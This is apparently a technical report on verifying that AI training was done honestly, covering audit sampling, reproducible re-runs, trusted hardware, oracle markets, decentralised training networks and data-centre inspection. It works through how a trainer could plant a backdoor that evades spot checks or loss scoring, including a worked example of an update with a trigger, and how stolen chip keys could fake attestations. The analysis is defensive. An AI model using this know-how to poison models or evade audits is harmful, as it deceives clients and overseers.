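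| Model | Steps between saved states | Distance between weights | OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 400 | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,000 | 100% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 2,000 | 11% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (image classifier) | 1 | 60% | 0% |

In the same comparison, the memorisation test of Proof-of-Training-Data left the attacker's 86% success rate on Qwen3-4B unchanged.

All these zeros apply only to intervals that the committee opens. If it opens 5% of intervals and the attacker's 100 steps fit inside one, the attack goes undetected 95% of the time, however good the test is.

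Su and colleagues estimate that auditing 5% of the intervals with a committee of five adds 14.3% to the computation of an unverified run. Their estimate is for the million-step run in the section on commitments, which saves only every 2,000th state.

The 14.3% figure looks low. Five committee members who each re-run 5% of the steps repeat a quarter of the training, so the figure is right only if repeating a step takes little more than half as long as running it the first time. The paper prices the committee's work at $6.20, and its listed deposits imply that the whole run costs about $24, which fits a quarter better than 14.3%.

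The deposit for this setting is $493, which is roughly the $24 divided by the 5% chance of detection, plus the committee's cost. It accounts for a provider that cheats to save work, but not for the value of a backdoor.

**Limits of the method.** The guarantee depends on an honest majority of the committee, because a tolerance test has no single right answer that a contract could compute. It covers only deviations that show up in the gradients of the trained weights. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimizer's state, which can move a model almost anywhere (see the section on commitments). That gap matters for most language-model training, which uses Adam. New hardware, software or training settings may require new tolerance limits. Su and colleagues ran the adaptive attack for only 100 steps, so they did not test whether a provider could accumulate permitted deviations over a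 million.

### Exact re-runs of a sample

Bitwise reproducible training makes spot checks simpler, since the checker only has to compare hashes. Gensyn describes a version of its Verde system in which one provider does the whole job and stores several checkpoints. The chain picks one interval between checkpoints at random, and a second provider re-runs it with RepOps. If the hashes differ, the two providers go through the usual dispute. Gensyn relies on a penalty much larger than the reward to keep the trainer honest.

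With 20 intervals and one check, the second provider does 5% of the work. The check always catches a trainer who invented the whole run, catches one who skipped two intervals 10% of the time, and catches a single poisoned step 5% of the time. For the $1 million backdoor, the deposit formula with r at zero gives $19 million, not much less than before. However, an honest trainer no longer risks losing the deposit through rounding. The scheme needs only one honest checker instead of an honest majority, but the client has to pay that checker, as the verifier's dilemma implies.

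RepOps made Open-1B's training about five times slower than with ordinary software, so it adds far more work for the trainer than a 5% check adds for the client. If the slowdown is that large, the client could instead pay for several complete runs on ordinary software, although it couldn't compare them exactly.

A checker with the same type of GPU as the trainer can avoid most of that slowdown. Xia and colleagues used the deterministic settings in ordinary software to rerun 2,100 training steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and got bit-identical results every time. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the settings and record-keeping made training 13 to 50% slower, depending on input length. The need for matching hardware and software is a real restriction in an open network, but a client who hires a named auditor can write it into the contract.

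One test used a 100-step run with three false records, which were a wrong loss, a wrong update size and a skipped update. The random check accepted seven targets, then stopped at the eighth, which had the wrong update size. It never reached the skipped update, although a separate test confirmed that the method could detect it. A passed audit shows only that the opened intervals match their records.

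### Sharing an audit among volunteers

Donaghy and colleagues want to check every training step of Open-1B by dividing the steps among many people. They released the training data, the code, a hash for every step, and a checkpoint every 100 steps. A volunteer downloads a checkpoint, replays part of the run on a single machine and compares the resulting hashes with the published ones.

The run took roughly 85,000 steps, if all of them were as large as those in its main phase. To check step 150, a volunteer has to start from the checkpoint at step 100 and repeat 50 steps, which takes an H100 more than 12 hours at 15 minutes per step. It makes more sense to hand out whole stretches of 100 steps. There are about 850 of these, and each takes an H100 about a day.

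A public list should assign each volunteer a stretch of the run, so that 850 people are enough to check all of it. If 850 people chose their stretches at random, about 37% of the stretches would have no checker, because others would have two or three. About 5,700 people would have to choose at random to leave fewer than one stretch unchecked on average. Until every stretch has been checked, the chance of having caught a single poisoned step equals the share of the run that people have checked.

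Anyone can check a volunteer's report of a mismatch by replaying that step. But when a volunteer reports that a stretch is fine, others can't tell whether they did the work, because they could have copied the correct hashes, which are already public. A hostile trainer could therefore register many volunteers who approve the poisoned stretch. Assigning each stretch to several volunteers at random would help, as would having known organisations check some stretches.

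### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor sealed off from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When a program starts inside the TEE, the chip hashes the program and uses the key to sign the hash, along with any results the program submits. This signed statement is called an attestation. A client or smart contract checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the agreed program.

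The program would hash the initial weights and the dataset as it reads them, train the model, and certify the hash of the final weights. Nobody would have to repeat the training, and the data and weights could stay secret. The client would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the seal.

Speed depends on the type of chip. Jin and colleagues trained a medium-sized image model entirely inside the sealed area of an ordinary processor, and it took 31 times as long as on a GPU. Larger language models didn't fit in the protected memory. NVIDIA's H100 GPU also has a sealed mode. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, put the slowdown at about 15%, but they work for a company that sells such services, and they simulated only running models, not training them. Training on many GPUs also requires sealing the connections between them, and Jin and colleagues describe support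 for this as inconsistent.

AFTune uses the sealed area only for spot checks. The trainer works at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs and commits to the state at the boundaries of blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. Later the client picks blocks at random, and a sealed program on the trainer's own machines recomputes them and reports the result. The client never sees the weights, so a company can offer fine-tuning of a secret model and still let customers check the work.

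For a 14-billion-parameter model with blocks of 4 layers and 16 steps, recording made training 11% slower, and the sealed program took about two minutes to check a block. The records took 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so 100,000 examples would take nearly 9 terabytes. The check allows for rounding differences, which brings the risks of any tolerance. In tests on inference, the 16-bit format BF16 needed a tolerance so wide that an attacker could exploit it, while FP32 didn't need one that wide.

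Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the hardware's sealed areas through side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation such as its timing or its use of shared memory. Chan and colleagues name Spectre and Foreshadow, two well-known attacks on processors. Srivastava and colleagues point out that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Whoever holds such a key can put genuine-looking signatures on statements about training that never took place. This matters more here than in an ordinary data centre, because the party with a reason to attack the chip also has physical possession of it.

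Chan and colleagues combine three methods. The contract provisionally accepts a result once the attestation arrives, others can dispute it for a time, and the contract demands a cryptographic proof for a random sample of fewer than 1% of results. This works for a service that answers many small requests, because at a 1% rate a provider who used a stolen key to fake 300 results would have a 95% chance of being checked at least once. A training run is a single large job, so a 1% chance of a check deters very little. It would be better to check a few intervals of every run.

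Liu and Sharma's Witnesses system scrambles its sealed program instead of running it on a sealed chip, so the program works on any machine but has no hardware protection.

### When reputation and contract law are enough

The deposit formula applies to any loss a trainer would suffer if caught, including lost business. A cloud company that would lose $50 million in future profits if a customer exposed a planted backdoor has more at stake than a trainer who posts the $21 million deposit, and it doesn't have to lock up any money. With a 5% chance of detection, its expected loss is $2.5 million, while the expected gain from the backdoor in the earlier example is less than $1 million.

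Courts also have advantages over a smart contract. A client that discovers fraud a year later, long after a challenge period would have ended, may still be able to sue. A court can award damages larger than the trainer's bond. It can also hear an explanation, so an honest trainer whose results differ because of rounding is less likely to lose its whole bond.

Relying on a trusted trainer works only if the client knows who the trainer is and can sue it, and if the trainer would lose more than it could gain by cheating. To give the client evidence, the agreement should fix the program, the data, the seeds and the type of hardware, and require the trainer to sign a hash of each checkpoint during the run and keep the checkpoints for as long as a claim is possible. An auditor can then repeat part of the run and show a court where it went wrong. Signed hashes in the client's own files work just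 as well for this purpose as hashes on a blockchain.

Spot checks suit most companies that pay a large provider to fine-tune a model for internal use. Their main risk is skipped work, which checking a small sample catches, and the provider has little to gain from putting a backdoor in one customer's model.

Reputation gives less protection against an employee who acts alone, because the company bears the loss and the employee keeps the gain. It offers little protection against a government that can compel the provider, or a buyer who would pay more for a backdoor than the provider is worth. New trainers have no reputation to lose, and Gensyn notes that they can build one only through another form of verification or through referrals from parties the client already trusts. An anonymous trainer can also abandon a bad reputation and start again under a new name, so a network of strangers has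 to rely on deposits and re-runs.

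## What running networks and auditors verify today

As of early December 2026, no public network appears to run the full scheme for training, in which a contract accepts a result, waits for challenges and slashes the stake of a trainer who loses one. The networks in use check narrower things. On Gensyn's live chain, people can re-run an AI model's answers to check them. Other networks train large models over the internet and pay participants mainly for updates that improve the model. Governments may one day want to check each other's data centres, but proposals for doing so rely on inspectors and secure hardware.

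### Gensyn's prediction markets

Gensyn opened a public test network in March 2025. Its main training product, RL Swarm, let people run small language models on their own machines. The models improved by answering questions and criticising each other's answers. According to Gensyn's *Overview*, the company has since paused RL Swarm and closed two smaller training products.

The published training figures for Gensyn's test network measure activity, not how much training was checked. *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*, a December 2025 press release carried by AAP, advertised more than two million trained models. *Gensyn's Vision*, published by the crypto exchange Binance, gives a figure of 230,000 trainings. RL Swarm recorded contributions on the chain under a lasting identity, which shows who took part but not whether anyone repeated their work.

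Gensyn now focuses on Delphi, a market where people bet on the answers to questions. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reported its launch on 22 April. Anyone could trade, but only invited users could create markets. Binance dates Gensyn's mainnet, the blockchain it runs for real-money transactions, to the same day, while The Block said the mainnet was still weeks away. The mainnet was running by May, according to Gensyn's *Building Delphi*.

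In its launch announcement, Gensyn said that "verifiable intelligent oracles, not insiders" would settle the markets. An oracle is a service that brings outside facts onto a blockchain. In practice, the person who created the market does much of the work. Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, written for the test network, describes the procedure:

1. The creator chooses an AI model and writes the prompt before trading starts.
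2. After the market closes, the creator has 24 hours to run the model.
3. The creator pastes the model's output into a form, selects the winning outcome and confirms it.
4. Holders of winning positions can then claim their money.

If the chosen model runs on a company's servers, as GPT-5.3 does, nobody else can be sure of reproducing its answer. The verifiable option uses an open model in REE, Gensyn's software for reproducible inference. These models have no internet access, so the creator looks up the facts and adds them to the prompt. REE then produces a receipt with hashes of the model version, the prompt, the settings and the output. Creators can also pay a provider to run REE for them.

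To check a receipt, a trader repeats the whole computation and compares the output. *Welcome*, Gensyn's developer documentation, distinguishes this from a quicker check that only recalculates the hashes inside the receipt. If a creator invented an answer and hashed it correctly, the receipt would pass the quick check but fail the re-run.

Re-running a computation doesn't check the facts in a model's prompt or the data used in training. Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* gives the example of a market on whether oil will exceed $120. If the market's creator enters a price of $107, the model answers "No". If the creator enters $130 by mistake, the model should answer "Yes", and anyone can reproduce that answer too, even though the price is wrong.

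**Disputes.** Gensyn's settlement instructions include no challenge period, challenger's bond or referee. A trader who finds a false receipt has good evidence, but the instructions describe no way to make the contract act on it. Gensyn's chain is a layer 2, but a fraud proof for its transactions would show only whether the contract processed the creator's choice correctly. There seem to be no public reports of a formal dispute over a Delphi settlement.

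Creators also have money at stake, since they provide a market's first funds, keep a position in it, and earn 1.5% of the trading volume if it settles. The published deterrents are a public count of the markets each creator has settled and the loss of the initial funds if the creator misses the deadline. Neither directly punishes a false settlement. At launch, the invitation list probably offered more protection than these deterrents.

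Software updates make it harder to use receipts as evidence. Some receipts from REE 0.7.0 fail a re-run in version 0.8.0 because Gensyn changed how certain long attention computations run. A receipt records the software version, but Gensyn doesn't list the version among the items covered by the final hash. A contract that slashed creators for failed receipts could therefore punish an honest one after an update.

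### A vote as the referee

Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* proposes settling oracle disputes by vote instead of re-running the disputed operation. An AI model gives the first answer, and token holders can overturn it if a large enough share of the votes, α, is against it.

Suppose the model is wrong with probability ε, and everyone except the attacker votes honestly. If the first answer is right, the attacker needs a share α of the votes to overturn it. If it is wrong, the attacker only has to stop the others from reaching α, which takes a little more than 1 − α. Gensyn measures the vulnerability as

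max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα},

which is smallest when α = 1 − ε. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, overturning an answer should therefore take 95% of the votes, and the vulnerability is 4.75%. But when the model does make a mistake, anyone with just over 5% of the votes can keep the wrong answer in place.

The calculation assumes that bets can't influence the first answer. Delphi's verifiable markets don't guarantee this, because a creator with a position in the market supplies the facts. Gensyn's example of a failed vote comes from Polymarket, a larger prediction market. One holder with over 25% of the tokens forced a "yes" on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States, although there was no evidence of a deal. Gensyn competes with Polymarket, so it has an interest in stressing such failures.

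A vote can settle whether something happened in the world, which re-running a computation cannot do. For a disputed training step, voting would be worse than recomputing, because the step has one correct result that a referee can compute.

According to Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, the client acts as referee in Judge, an evaluation system that uses Verde. In the first demonstration, RL Swarm models bet on reasoning problems.

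Binance's roadmap listed "auditable training" for the third quarter of 2026. The closest thing Gensyn has released is Open-1B, with its volunteer audit.

### Networks that train large models

Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Templar have trained much larger models than Gensyn's swarms have, using computers in different places connected over the internet. Each participant trains on its own share of the data for a while, compresses the resulting change to the weights and sends it to the others. The descriptions below come from the projects themselves, which all have a commercial interest in making their methods look reliable.

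| Network | What a participant submits | What others check | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psyche (Nous Research) | Compressed weight updates | Whether updates arrived; similarity to a repeated computation | Consilience, 40 billion parameters, begun May 2025 |
| Templar | Compressed weight updates | Whether an update lowers the loss | Covenant-72B, 72 billion, released March 2026 |
| Prime Intellect | Answers to practice problems | Whether the declared model produced them | INTELLECT-2, 32 billion, released May 2025 |

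Psyche keeps the state of a training run in a program on the Solana blockchain. The program uses a random seed to assign data to participants, and randomly chosen witnesses confirm which updates have arrived. Their confirmations don't show that the training was done correctly. Psyche's design also allows a second participant to repeat some of the work and check that the two updates are similar, since ordinary GPUs don't produce bit-identical results. A participant that fails this check can lose its place in the run. Like any check with a tolerance, it can miss small changes to an update.

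Templar runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in its own currency according to scores that validators post. A validator measures the current model's loss on a sample of text before and after applying one participant's update. A bigger improvement earns a higher score. Validators also check whether the update helps more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, as it should if the participant trained on the assigned text. Proof-of-Training-Data relies on the same memorisation effect. An update that doesn't help earns little or nothing, and validators can leave it out of the shared model.

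In 2024, Prime Intellect trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 across several countries, mostly with participants it had approved. For INTELLECT-2, it opened part of the training to outside participants it had not approved. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and its weights are adjusted to favor whatever led to correct answers. The outside participants ran the model on their machines to generate the attempts, and Prime Intellect computed the weight updates itself.

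INTELLECT-2's checking method, TOPLOC, requires each machine to submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal numbers with its answer. A validator then runs the answer through the model and compares fingerprints, allowing for rounding differences. This is much quicker than generating the answer because the validator can process all the tokens at once. The protocol can reject false work and take some of the worker's deposit. But TOPLOC verifies only inference, so anyone who wants to know where INTELLECT-2's weights came from still has to trust Prime Intellect's trainer. The company's larger INTELLECT-3, with 106 billion parameters, was trained on a single conventional cluster, so it provides no evidence about verification among strangers.

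### Useful updates and correct updates

Loss scoring and proof of correct execution give different guarantees, because a participant can break the rules and still produce a useful update, or follow them and produce one that doesn't help.

Take a model that predicts y = w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 is 1 on every example and x2 is 1 only if a secret trigger phrase appears. The target is 2, the weights are 1 and 0, and the loss is half the squared error. On ordinary text the model predicts 1, so the loss is 0.5. Two participants send these updates:

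| | Change to w1 | Change to w2 | Loss on ordinary text | Prediction with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| Backdoored | +0.5 | +5 | 0.125 | 6.5 |

The validator gives both updates the same score because its sample doesn't contain the trigger. A re-run would expose the second update because the gradient for w2 is the error times x2, which is 0 on all the declared data.

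Real networks limit each attacker's influence by combining many updates and restricting the size of each. But a backdoor doesn't have to raise the loss on ordinary text, and attackers could spread it over several identities or many rounds. Loss scoring wouldn't flag these updates as long as each one lowered the loss.

A participant who trains on pirated books or the benchmark's test questions may also earn a good score. An honest participant can earn nothing if an update from an unusual batch raises the loss on the validator's sample.

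Scoring works on ordinary software, requires validators to run a few forward passes per update, and catches participants who send random numbers or do nothing. That may be enough for people who only want a capable model and intend to test it themselves. A client who paid for a declared dataset and procedure would learn little from the scores about whether either was used.

Allen and colleagues note that the industry has mostly tried to show that decentralised training of large models is feasible, and they ask for more rigorous cost comparisons with centralised platforms. Evidence of feasibility is not enough for verification either. Covenant-72B is strong evidence that strangers can train a large model together, but it doesn't show that any particular weight update followed the rules.

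### Checking a data centre under an agreement

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would also want to know what others were training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Its *Summary* (2026) of a longer paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart says it would help to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do.

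An inspector standing next to a computer can't see what it is calculating. Recomputation is one way to find out. In outline, it could work as follows:

1. Devices on the data centre's network record what goes in and out of groups of chips, and the operator commits to the records with hashes.
2. The inspectors choose some records at random, at a time the operator can't predict.
3. A separate cluster that both sides trust re-runs the declared program on those records.
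4. The cluster reports only whether the results match, so the weights and data stay inside the building.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes this kind of limited disclosure, in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims and the operator withholds its model weights, training data and evaluation questions. Amodo, a hardware firm, is building a pilot recomputation system, so it would benefit if governments adopted the idea. It expects inspectors to combine such checks with intelligence work, whistleblowers and audits.

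A client who pays for one training run wants to know whether the declared work was done correctly. These checks also have to show a government whether the data centre did anything else.

Suppose a site runs 10,000 GPUs for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours. Inspectors re-run a sample of the recorded work and everything matches, but the records cover only 90% of those hours. The other 720,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 22 training runs the size of Open-1B, which used around 32,000 GPU-hours, and even checking all the declared work would not reveal those runs.

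Other evidence has to cover that gap. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes several approaches that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed in May. FAR.AI, which organised the event with the Center for AI Safety, funds and promotes research in this area. One approach is to measure the power that chips draw, which can show roughly what type of work they are doing. Because the measurements are coarse, they reveal fewer commercial secrets.

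Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research institute, proposed testing a chip's memory. In the usual form of the test, the inspector sends enough random data to fill the memory and soon afterwards asks questions about it. The chip can answer in time only if it stored the data, which leaves no room for a hidden model.

Inspectors could also use confidential computing, which runs programs in sealed areas of recent chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) sets out two approaches to it. Participants at the workshop warned that present systems are usually unsuitable for large-scale training. Physical attacks on the chips are also a greater risk when the suspected cheat is a government that owns the building.

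### Why these proposals rarely use a public chain

Secrecy is the main obstacle to letting anyone challenge the training of the most valuable models, because no government or AI company would publish those models' weights. Even a public series of hashes could show rivals when a training run started and how fast it was going.

The states involved also know each other, so they need a smart contract less. They can agree on inspectors, exchange signed hashes, generate random numbers together and give the referee a computing cluster. A bond would also do little to deter a government that expects a military advantage from cheating, so the penalty would have to be political or economic.

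A chain could still store timestamped commitments, but a shared log run by the parties could also store them without showing them to everyone else.

Here too, verification of training is less advanced than verification of inference. According to FAR.AI, the workshop emphasized proving which version of a model is running, because current methods can do it and companies have their own reasons to want it. Evidence about training, such as the amount of computation used, was listed for future research.

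Training over the internet could make the inspectors' job harder, because those who watch only the largest data centres could miss a run spread across many smaller sites. If a public chain coordinates the run, inspectors can at least see that it exists, but the chain won't show them where the machines are or what data they actually used. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a July workshop in Seoul includes a paper on how far distributed training threatens the governance of computing power, and on possible countermeasures.
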